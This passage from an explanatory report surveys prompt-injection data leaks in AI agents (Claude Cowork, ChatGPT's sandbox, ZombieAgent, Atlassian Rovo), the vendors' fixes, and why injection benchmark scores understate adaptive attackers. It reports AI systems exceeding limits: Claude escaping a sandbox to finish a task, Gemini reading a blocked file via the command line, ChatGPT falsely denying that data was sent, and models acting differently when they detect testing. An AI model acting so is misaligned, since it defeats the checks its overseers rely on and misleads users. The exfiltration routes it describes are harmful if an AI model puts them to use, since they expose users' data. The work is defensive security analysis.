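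Some vendors didn't consider such leaks to be flaws. Willison records that xAI closed Rehberger's 2024 reports about Grok, which included data leaks, as informational. When a researcher reported in November 2025 that Google's coding tool Antigravity leaked data through images, Google classed it as intended behaviour. Google did publicly list data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in Antigravity, and said that the company was working on it.

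Removing links usually hurts users more than removing images. Dana can open a link to check the source of a claim, so without links it is harder for her to notice when planted text has distorted an answer. Salesforce's approach keeps links to trusted sites but creates work for customers. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned administrators to list every outside site their agents needed or face disruption. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells them to add each connected data source by hand.

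If colleagues keep complaining about missing links, an administrator may be tempted to approve too many sites. PromptArmor advises against broad entries on the approved list that cover sites where anyone can post content, because one such entry can undo the protection. Salesforce has also accepted more interruptions for other actions. In August 2025, it announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce would ask for confirmation before steps such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, and warned customers to expect more of these requests.

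As a compromise, an assistant could hold back outside images until the user asks for them, as many mail programs do. An attacker would then need the user to click, though some users would click without thinking. How much users lose when images are held back depends on the task. Someone using an assistant to choose a sofa would miss the pictures, but Dana can read a summary of fourteen emails without loading an image from a stranger's website.

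## Did cutting the network access of tools and sandboxes stop the leaks?

The first limits on network access usually didn't stop the leaks. Between October 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported leaks from Claude, ChatGPT and Atlassian's Rovo. Each product limited what its tools could connect to, but the data left by routes that the limits didn't cover. The vendors have since closed most of these routes, and every fix whose details are public tightened the limits.

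| Product | Limit | What the limit missed | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Code could connect only to approved sites | An approved service accepted files for anyone's account | Requests to that service need the session's own credential |
| ChatGPT's code sandbox | Code could make no direct connections | Looking up a website's name | Fix complete on 20 February 2026, details not public |
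| ChatGPT with a mailbox | ChatGPT could not alter a web address | A choice among ready-made addresses | Most links from emails must already be public |
| Claude's page-fetching tool | Only addresses from the user, a search or an earlier page | Links that an attacker put in an earlier page | The tool no longer follows those links |
| Atlassian Rovo | Administrators could switch off web search | A separate tool for opening pages | No confirmed fix |

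### Leaks that never reach the screen

Blocking images works because an assistant's answer has to pass through software that displays it. An agent can send data without displaying anything. It can open a web page with a fetching tool that runs on the vendor's servers, or write a short program and run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the program from everything else. As in ShadowLeak, there would be no image for Dana's mail program to remove and no request from her browser to block.

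Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), a team at eBay, measured such leaks in a test agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small openly available model. They planted instructions in the titles and descriptions that appear when software previews a link. The attack worked in about 89% of 480 runs, and it could work even when the agent's final answer looked harmless. A leading model would probably follow the instructions less often, but when it did, a user who read the answer carefully would be no more likely to notice the leak than with the small model.

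The vendor may not notice the leak either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that when planted text gets an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Claude's file leaks

In 2025, Anthropic gave network access to the sandbox where Claude runs code. By default, the sandbox could reach only a short allowlist of sites, mainly for downloading software packages. That October, Rehberger noticed that the first site on the list was Anthropic's own service for developers.

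Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the service accepts files of up to 30 megabytes and stores them in the account whose key comes with the request. The allowlist checked where a request was going but not whose account would receive the file, so a planted document could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's account. In Rehberger's demonstration, the data was the user's last conversation, which Claude could look up through a new memory feature.

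Rehberger's attack worked the first time, but Claude then refused for a long while, apparently because a key in the middle of a document looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually found a version that looked harmless enough to work.

Rehberger reported the leak through Anthropic's bug bounty programme on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, classing it as a model safety issue. OpenAI had used almost the same label for his first report on ChatGPT's memory. The label suggests that the fix is a better-behaved model, whereas Rehberger blamed the default network settings. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and attributed the closure to a mistake in its process.

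Anthropic had warned users in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending private information to malicious third parties, and had recommended watching Claude and stopping it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger thought users might still assume that the default setting was safe. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, an undated help page, carries the same warning and lists an injection classifier that stops the task if it detects an attack. The page doesn't show whether the classifier was already running in October 2025, but if it was, it missed Rehberger's document.

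Rehberger suggested a simple fix, letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic had not done this by 12 January 2026, when it released Cowork, an agent that works on a folder of the user's files. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork had the same gap. The researchers gave Cowork a folder of property records, uploaded a document with hidden instructions, and asked for an analysis. Without asking for approval, Cowork sent a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the researchers' account.

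That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records in the same way. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's contest, so choosing the most resistant model did not prevent this leak. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts either model resisted before an attack worked.

Anthropic had released Cowork as a "research preview with unique risks" and told users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison objected that this was unfair to people who aren't programmers. It does seem a lot to ask of Dana, who would have to recognise a suspicious upload among the commands that Cowork runs. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic first stressed monitoring by users and then promised to update Cowork's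 virtual machine, the simulated computer in which its code runs.

Anthropic has since described its fix, a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the credential issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. The fix is close to what Rehberger had proposed. Anthropic doesn't say when it made the change or whether the code tool in ordinary Claude chats received it too.

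Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now prefers to call it a "capability grant", because approving a site also approves everything that anyone can do there. Google's coding tool, Antigravity, was a starker example. Willison noted in November 2025 that its browser's default allowlist included a site that lets anyone record the requests it receives.

### A sandbox with one way out

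OpenAI set a stricter limit on ChatGPT's code sandbox, which was supposed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) confirms that ordinary attempts to connect failed. But the sandbox could still look up website names, as a computer does before it connects to a site. Other servers pass such a look-up along to the server responsible for that name, which an attacker can own, so the look-up could carry data out even without a connection to the site. Microsoft had made a similar promise about Copilot's sandbox, but Cato's researchers got data out of it in ReLeak.

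Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and share. This one was set up to act as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the GPT gave a plausible assessment while sending it and the patient's name to the researchers' server. ChatGPT normally shows the user what a GPT is about to send to an outside service, and to whom, but here it showed nothing. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it hadn't.

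The researchers could also use the same route to send commands into the sandbox and read the results, and neither the commands nor the results passed through the model's safety checks.

Check Point thinks ChatGPT didn't resist because it assumed the sandbox couldn't send data out, and so didn't recognise the transfer. This is an inference about the model's reasons, though ChatGPT's confident denial to the user is consistent with it. If Check Point is right, the two layers of defence were not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fixed rule has a gap in 1 case in 100 and a careful model misses 1 attack in 10. Both would fail in 1 case in 1,000 if the failures were unrelated. But if the model doesn't check for attacks that the rule is supposed to block, both fail in 1 case in 100, and the model adds no protection.

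The case is weak evidence of how well models resist malicious instructions in a stranger's email, because the instructions here came from the GPT's builder or, in another version of the attack, from a prompt the user had copied from a website and pasted into the chat. Instruction-hierarchy training gives both sources authority.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its findings. Neither company has said what the fix was.

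### A switch that left a tool on

Administrators can turn off web search in Atlassian's Rovo for a whole organisation, but PromptArmor found that Rovo could still contact outside websites because the setting left the tool that opens search results available. In its demonstration, a user uploaded a task-management guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo then opened an outside web address to which it had added the contents of tickets and Confluence documents. No safeguard checked whether Rovo had made up the address itself. When the user reopened the chat later, she saw suggested changes to her tickets but no trace of the leak.

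The Hacker News (2026) objects to PromptArmor calling the attack zero-click, because the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request. Still, neither step is unusual, and PromptArmor says the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket from outside.

PromptArmor reported the leak on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers, but had sent nothing more when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August. On 8 August, The Hacker News found no confirmed fix and noted that the finding rested on PromptArmor's work alone. Atlassian had fixed RovoBlast, a separate flaw in prefilled links, on 8 July, but that evidently hadn't stopped this leak. No later update appears to be public, so as of December 2026 outsiders don't know whether the leak still works.

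Companies can block Rovo in particular programs, but on a site that runs several programs from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat stay available as long as any of those programs still has it. An administrator could easily misread this control, as with the web-search switch.

Anthropic's network settings have similar exceptions, which its documentation does mention. The help page on creating files says that disabling network access removes the risk of a leak from the sandbox "entirely", but it also notes that connectors, which link Claude to services such as a mailbox, can still communicate whatever the setting. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, also from Anthropic, adds that the settings don't apply to web search, page fetching or Claude's browser extension. Even a careful reader could mistake the default for the Team plan, because one passage on the file creation page says network access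 is off and another says it is on for package sites.

Since October 2026, new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans have run on the company's servers, in a temporary environment that can't reach the user's home or office network. Anthropic acknowledges that this isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". If Dana connected her mailbox and allowed Claude to send messages, Claude could still read the stranger's email and send Dana's salary in a message, wherever its code was running.

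### ZombieAgent and the ready-made addresses

In ShadowLeak, a planted email made ChatGPT's research agent put an employee's details into a web address and open it. OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had found them. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware, which had also demonstrated ShadowLeak, got past this restriction. A new email supplied a set of ready-made addresses, and ChatGPT leaked the data through its choice of which to open, without altering any of them, much as the choice of images had leaked data in CamoLeak. Radware doesn't make clear whether the restriction was a fixed rule or trained behavior, but it would have failed against this attack either way.

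OpenAI had also tried to separate ChatGPT's memory from connected services such as Gmail. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service, it could not use its memory in the same chat, presumably to stop an email from planting a memory. But ChatGPT could still use its memory before opening the mailbox, and a file that the user shared could still change its memory. Radware used these gaps to plant a memory that made ChatGPT return to the attacker's email whenever the user wrote something. In another demonstration, the planted instructions altered the user's stored medical history, which could have led to harmful advice without leaking any data.

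Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025 and three days later supplied a version of the attack that worked every time. OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the report, compared with about seven for ShadowLeak. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links that come from emails, with exceptions such as links in a well-known public index. The stranger who wrote to Dana could still list any number of addresses, but ChatGPT would not open newly invented ones.

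### Opening only addresses that are already public

In January 2026, OpenAI published the reasoning behind this approach. It considered allowing agents to visit only well-known sites, but found that too strict and too easy to get around. People visit many obscure sites, and frequent false alarms would teach them to click through warnings. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against its crawler's record of the public web, regardless of the site's reputation. An address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.

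OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking user data through the URL itself. It doesn't guarantee that a page is truthful or that it's free of harmful instructions and attempts to trick the user.

The check can't fully stop leaks through addresses either. In an Embrace The Red commentary on OpenAI's technical paper, Rehberger notes that an agent could still leak data through its choice of which already public addresses to visit, as the paper also acknowledges. Leaking a salary figure this way might take a handful of visits, while leaking the text of fourteen emails would take thousands. Rehberger suggests that an agent should never open the same address twice in one session, which would slow such a leak further. He still calls the check a significant improvement.

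Rehberger also worried that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and would build products without it. OpenAI says it has extended the check to page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and that small programs users build inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox meant to detect unexpected communication and ask for consent. But in April 2026, PromptArmor found OpenAI's Codex leaking messages through a displayed image, which is roughly what Rehberger had feared. The check also applies only when software fetches an address, so it did not cover the name look-ups that Check Point used. OpenAI finished closing that route more than three weeks after it published its account of the check.

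Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's page-fetching tool. According to the documentation when the tool was released to developers in September 2025, Claude could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Anthropic warned there that some risk remained. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul used the permission to follow links in fetched pages to extract a user's personal details. Paul's website showed the planted text only to Claude, so a person checking the site would not have seen it.

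The rule would have stopped an attack like ShadowLeak, but not one like ZombieAgent, which Radware had made public about six months before Willison's post. Anyone who knew about ZombieAgent and read Anthropic's documentation could have spotted the gap. Anthropic apparently found it before Paul reported it, and has since removed the permission.

### Gaps in rules and errors of judgement

While a gap is open, the model is the last defence. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan test worked about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Once the vendor closes the gap, these rates no longer matter for that route. For example, Cowork's proxy will reject an attacker's key even if a malicious document has fooled Claude.

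Anthropic goes further and argues that the model layer couldn't have helped with the Cowork leak because it had nothing anomalous to catch. That seems too strong, since Claude repeatedly refused Rehberger's version of the attack because something in it did look anomalous. A request to upload a user's file with a key from a stranger's document ought to look odd to a careful reader.

In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud passwords to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request appeared to come from the user, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. Either blocking the outgoing connection or denying Claude access to the password file would have stopped the leak.

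Fixed limits can also make human oversight easier. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default and lets Claude work inside it without asking permission at each step. Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84%. With fewer requests to read, the user may be more likely to notice a dangerous one.

Engineers can look for gaps in network restrictions before attackers find them. Rehberger found one by reading a short list of approved sites, and he suspected that other sites on the list might allow similar leaks. For each tool, engineers can check what it can send, to whom, and whether every setting meant to restrict it works. They have no comparable list of the wordings that might fool a model.

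But new product features also add new routes for data to leak. Cowork inherited its gap from an older tool, and attackers could steal more through it because Cowork worked on a folder of the user's own files. Rovo's page-opening tool stayed active when search was off, and ChatGPT's memory became more dangerous once ChatGPT could also read mail. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, but the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. New features tend to need custom code like this, which few people have yet tried to break.

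A capable model can find gaps too. In the Antigravity attack that Willison described, a web page contained instructions for Gemini to collect passwords from a developer's project. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the file that held them, but Gemini found a way to read the file through the command line. Anthropic reports that Claude has "helpfully" escaped from a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. It also reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

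## How can models pass injection tests and still leak in use?

An injection test measures how often a particular set of attacks works on a model under fixed conditions. A real attacker needs only one attack that works. She can keep trying in private until she finds it, then send it to everyone who uses the same assistant. Many tests also use attacks that people wrote for other models, and leave out the product features through which data has leaked. A model can resist more than 99% of the attacks in a test and still leak data in use.

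### What the makers report

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, in 37 scenarios that involve writing code, using tools or operating a computer through its graphical interface. The attacks are designed to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data, deleting files or making a payment.

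| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the defences that Anthropic adds specifically against prompt injection.

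Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 was also less likely than any other model in the comparison to refuse malicious requests from its own users. Resisting injected instructions and refusing users' malicious requests are evidently somewhat separate skills, and training can improve one while the other gets worse.

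*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, covers an older test of agents that operate a web browser. The results show how much the added safeguards contribute.

| Model | Browser attacks that worked without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

The figure for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, is one success in 148. Safeguards provided most of the protection for Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, but added almost none for Mythos Preview. In a separate test of agents operating a computer, the success rate of a single attack attempt fell from 17.8% on Opus 4.6 to 0.43% on Mythos Preview.

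OpenAI's figures have improved more slowly. In August 2026, indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic. In October, OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct attacks by users (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the two tests are comparable, the success rate of direct attacks fell by about four fifths in two months, from 0.05% to 0.01%, while that of indirect attacks fell by only about a quarter, to 2.87%.

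Google has trained Gemini to resist prompt injection since at least the spring of 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) described using an automated attacker to write planted instructions meant to extract sensitive information, and training Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. The company said the training significantly lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks.

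Progress since 2025 is harder to measure. In the Gray Swan contest described earlier, 0.5% of attempts worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Fable 5.1's 0.1% is not directly comparable with the Opus 4.5 figure, because contestants attacked Opus 4.5 directly, whereas Fable 5.1 faced a selection of existing attacks. Anthropic has also stopped reporting benchmark results for some older models because the contests had targeted them, which would have made the comparison unfair. The fall in successful attacks from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is the clearest evidence of progress, because both models took the same tests.

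### One attempt or a hundred

A success rate for one attempt understates the danger from an attacker who can try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that one attempt works | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
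|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

When p is small, cutting it to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a real gain, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can easily make a thousand attempts.

The formula assumes attempts are independent, but the published results show they aren't. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, without safeguards, worked 17.8% of the time, and that the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight. Some of the test's scenarios were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, which an average hides. In an extreme case, if attacks always worked in a fifth of the scenarios and never in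 the rest, the average would be 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 200.

Benchmark results for newer Claude models are also lower than the formula predicts, but by a smaller margin. An attack that succeeds 0.4% of the time against Opus 5 should succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 5.8% of the time, but the measured rate was 4.8%. An attacker can also do better than the formula predicts by choosing different wordings instead of repeating one. In Rahman and Kim's experiment on GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 52% with one wording to 82% with two and 96% with three, whereas independent attempts would have given 77% and 89%.

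The assumption of independence fails more seriously when one attack reaches many people. Suppose the stranger sends the same email to 1,000 offices that use Dana's assistant, and the assistant obeys 1% of malicious emails. If the outcome in each office is independent, about 10 of the 1,000 will leak data. If the outcome depends only on the email's wording, one email in a hundred will work in every office and the other 99 will work in none. The average is 10 leaks per email in both cases. But in the second case the stranger can test emails on a private account, find one that works after about 100 attempts on average, and send only that one, which will then work in all 1,000 offices, including Dana's.

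Real attacks fall between these extremes. Radware's final email worked every time in its own tests of ChatGPT, while OpenAI measured a 50% success rate for what was apparently the same attack. Dana's mailbox and request also differ from those in the stranger's practice account. Anthropic's card pessimistically states that one successful email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. That is too strong for a model whose behaviour varies between runs, but it describes the danger better than the formula does.

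When a vendor learns of a working attack email and blocks it, the email stops working against all users at once, and the attacker has to find another. The success rate for new attempts then matters again, because it determines how long the search will take. It matters much less in the weeks between the first success and the fix.

Low success rates are also uncertain because they are based on very few successes. Fable 5.1's 0.07% on the Gray Swan benchmark comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, so the true rate for the benchmark's attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. Whether those five attacks were flukes or would work again matters more to an attacker than the exact rate.

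### Attacks written for the defence they meet

Testing against a fixed set of attacks favours the defender, who can train against similar ones. In use, an attacker can study the finished defence and write a new attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured the difference by retesting twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters, and Spotlighting was one of the twelve.

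Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. They revised their attacks against each defence, partly with automated search, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a contest with prize money, more than 500 people together beat every defence they faced.

The study shows that a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks can mean almost nothing once someone studies the defence. It doesn't show that 90% of attacks work on ChatGPT or Copilot, because the researchers could make many attempts, knew which defence they faced, and mostly tested single defences on models older than those of 2026. Guo and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with fixed tests at OpenAI, where their trained model resisted every attack in a fixed test but gradually gave way to a new attacking model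 trained against it.

The same problem affects the benchmark in Anthropic's card. Models that took part in Gray Swan's contests usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because contestants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that the contestants didn't target. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from attacks written for other models. Gray Swan partly made up for this by choosing attacks that had worked on several models, but an attacker who targeted Fable 5.1 and revised her attacks would probably still do better than 1.0%.

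Gray Swan's contest also shows that a low average success rate per attempt can mislead, because determined people still got through. About 3% of attempts succeeded, but the average contestant made 586 attempts and succeeded almost 19 times. A few skilled contestants probably had most of the successes.

Outsiders have since written attacks for the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* plants instructions in tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The instructions tell the model to steal data, lock files for ransom or tamper with systems, and are modelled on leaks that PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products.

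| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

These rates are much higher than those the models' makers report. OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol would grow to only about 17% over five independent attempts, half of what PromptArmor measured. Opus 5 did worse on PromptArmor's benchmark than in 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises that its benchmark has the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the average malicious email, though it may be a better guide to what a skilled attacker would send, since she would also choose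 attacks that work.

The PromptArmor results also support the makers' claim of progress. GPT-6 Astra failed less than a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, and both Gemini 4 models failed even less often. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 is larger than their margins of error, but the margins of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap, so these results aren't enough for a company to choose between those two.

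### What a score leaves out

A single score averages results from very different kinds of work. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat, and didn't reveal Irarrázaval's secret in more than 6,000 emails. But most of the browser attacks succeeded when it had no safeguards. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1's failures were also concentrated in one kind of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used tools. A mail assistant like Dana's mostly uses tools, so her risk from attacks like those in the benchmark is probably low. But if her employer gave the same model control of a browser, the overall score of 1.0% would understate her risk.

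Tests also leave out features that products add later. An injection test usually plants text in something the agent reads and checks what the agent does. It doesn't cover a link that submits the stranger's words as Dana's own request, as in Reprompt and RovoBlast, so a model could resist every indirect attack in a test and still obey the words in that link. An ordinary test of one task also wouldn't show how a false memory affects the assistant three weeks later. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in Gray Swan's contest, still leaked customer records through Cowork.

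A benchmark can also overstate the risk of leaks, because it usually counts an attack as successful when the agent takes the harmful action, even if a real product would have blocked it. If the browser refuses to load an image from the stranger's website, Dana's salary stays private even though the model failed. A model with a 5% attack success rate in a test might therefore leak nothing in a product whose fixed rules have no gaps. LLMail-Inject scored the model together with the defences in front of it, but its simulated assistant had few of the features of a real one.

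Developers also often test several defences at once, so it's unclear how much of the result is due to the model. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's general safety classifiers switched on. These detect dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and when one is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. That happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs, so a large part of Fable 5.1's reported coding score comes from Opus 4.8.

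In this case Anthropic published enough to separate the two. Attacks worked in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled, so the replacement made no visible difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because the classifiers chose which runs went to which model. Outsiders may find this harder to check in future, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave the blocking classifiers on, saying that more capable models need stricter security during testing. The other companies' models in the benchmark ran with whatever safeguards their public versions include, so the gap between Claude and its competitors isn't purely a difference between models either.

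The benchmark score also omits protections that Anthropic's products have. Many of them scan tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Claude Code adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently, which would make a real product safer than the benchmark score implies.

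The Opus 4.6 results suggest that such layers help less against a persistent attacker. In the browser test, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 80% to 7%. In the graphical-interface test, where the attacker had up to 200 attempts, they cut it only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The last two percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so that test may have had only 14 scenarios, and the difference between the two tests could be partly due to luck or to the different tasks. But it is consistent with the Microsoft contest, where some teams got through even though the combined detectors caught almost everything.

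Finally, a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, as Irarrázaval's assistant did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the reasons for caution about its alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It also warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Those tests aren't about injection, but the warning applies equally well to injection tests, where an agent may be given so many malicious emails that it can tell it is being tested.

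### Is a low success rate enough?

The main argument for taking low success rates seriously is that they make attacks more work. On the computer-use test, an attacker needed an average of about six attempts for each success against Opus 4.6 and more than 230 against Mythos Preview. Someone who has to write and check each attempt by hand would give up well before 230. Google has suggested that criminals neglected these attacks partly because compromised assistants were too unreliable to be useful, and models that resist injection better make them even less reliable for attackers. Each failed attempt also gives the vendor a chance to notice the attack and block the next version.

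A model's own resistance also protects against harms that fixed rules can't prevent. If the stranger's email only makes Dana's summary misleading, no data leaves, so an allowlist has nothing to block. If her job requires the assistant to reply to customers, it needs permission to email strangers, and its judgement stops it from including the wrong file. Fixed rules have had gaps in almost every product whose leaks became public, and while a gap is open, the model is the only remaining protection. When training works well, it also inconveniences the user much less than a restriction such as Lockdown Mode.

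The argument against relying on low rates is that security engineers normally want a barrier that holds even when someone is trying to break it. Willison objects to a 95% detection rate because attackers look for the other 5%. Raising the rate to 99.9% makes the search longer, but attackers can automate it, as Cato's researchers did with AI agents. David C takes a similar view in his December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He recommends that developers treat injection as a risk that will remain, limit what a model can do after a successful injection, and reconsider using a language model at all if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

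The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different attackers in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users of an assistant receive 100,000 unrelated malicious emails a year, and that better training cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1%. The number of leaks falls from about 1,000 to about 100. Now suppose that one patient attacker wants a particular company's files and can make 1,000 independent attempts. The same training cuts her chance of success from almost 100% to 63%. The company's security chief would be right to call that inadequate, even though the vendor could correctly say that the training prevented nine in ten leaks from the unrelated emails.

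The second attacker is more worrying for a business assistant, and the tests measure her success least well. She will choose the product's weakest feature, revise her attack after each failure and practise out of sight. *The Attacker Moves Second* and PromptArmor's results suggest that she would succeed considerably more often than the rates in system cards imply. Willison and David C are therefore right that a company shouldn't rely on the model alone when a single leak would do serious harm. A fixed rule that blocks the relevant route would stop her however many emails she wrote, provided the rule has no gap.

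That condition often fails, which is the best reason to keep improving the models. Suppose a fixed rule has a gap that stays open for 30 days before someone reports it, and an attacker who knows about it can make 20 independent attempts a day without attracting attention. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, she has about a 55% chance of getting in within four days. With a better model that lowers the rate to 0.1%, she has about a 45% chance over the whole month. The better model wouldn't make the gap safe, but it would often give the vendor time to close it.

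Buyers could judge these trade-offs better if developers published more than an average. The most useful figures would be the success rates of an attacker who can revise her attacks, reported separately for each product, with its added defences both on and off. Developers could also retest every attack that worked once and report how often it works again on other accounts and with differently worded user requests. If two models both fail 1% of the time, the one whose failures are scattered flukes would be much safer for Dana than the one whose failures come from a few emails that work on everybody.
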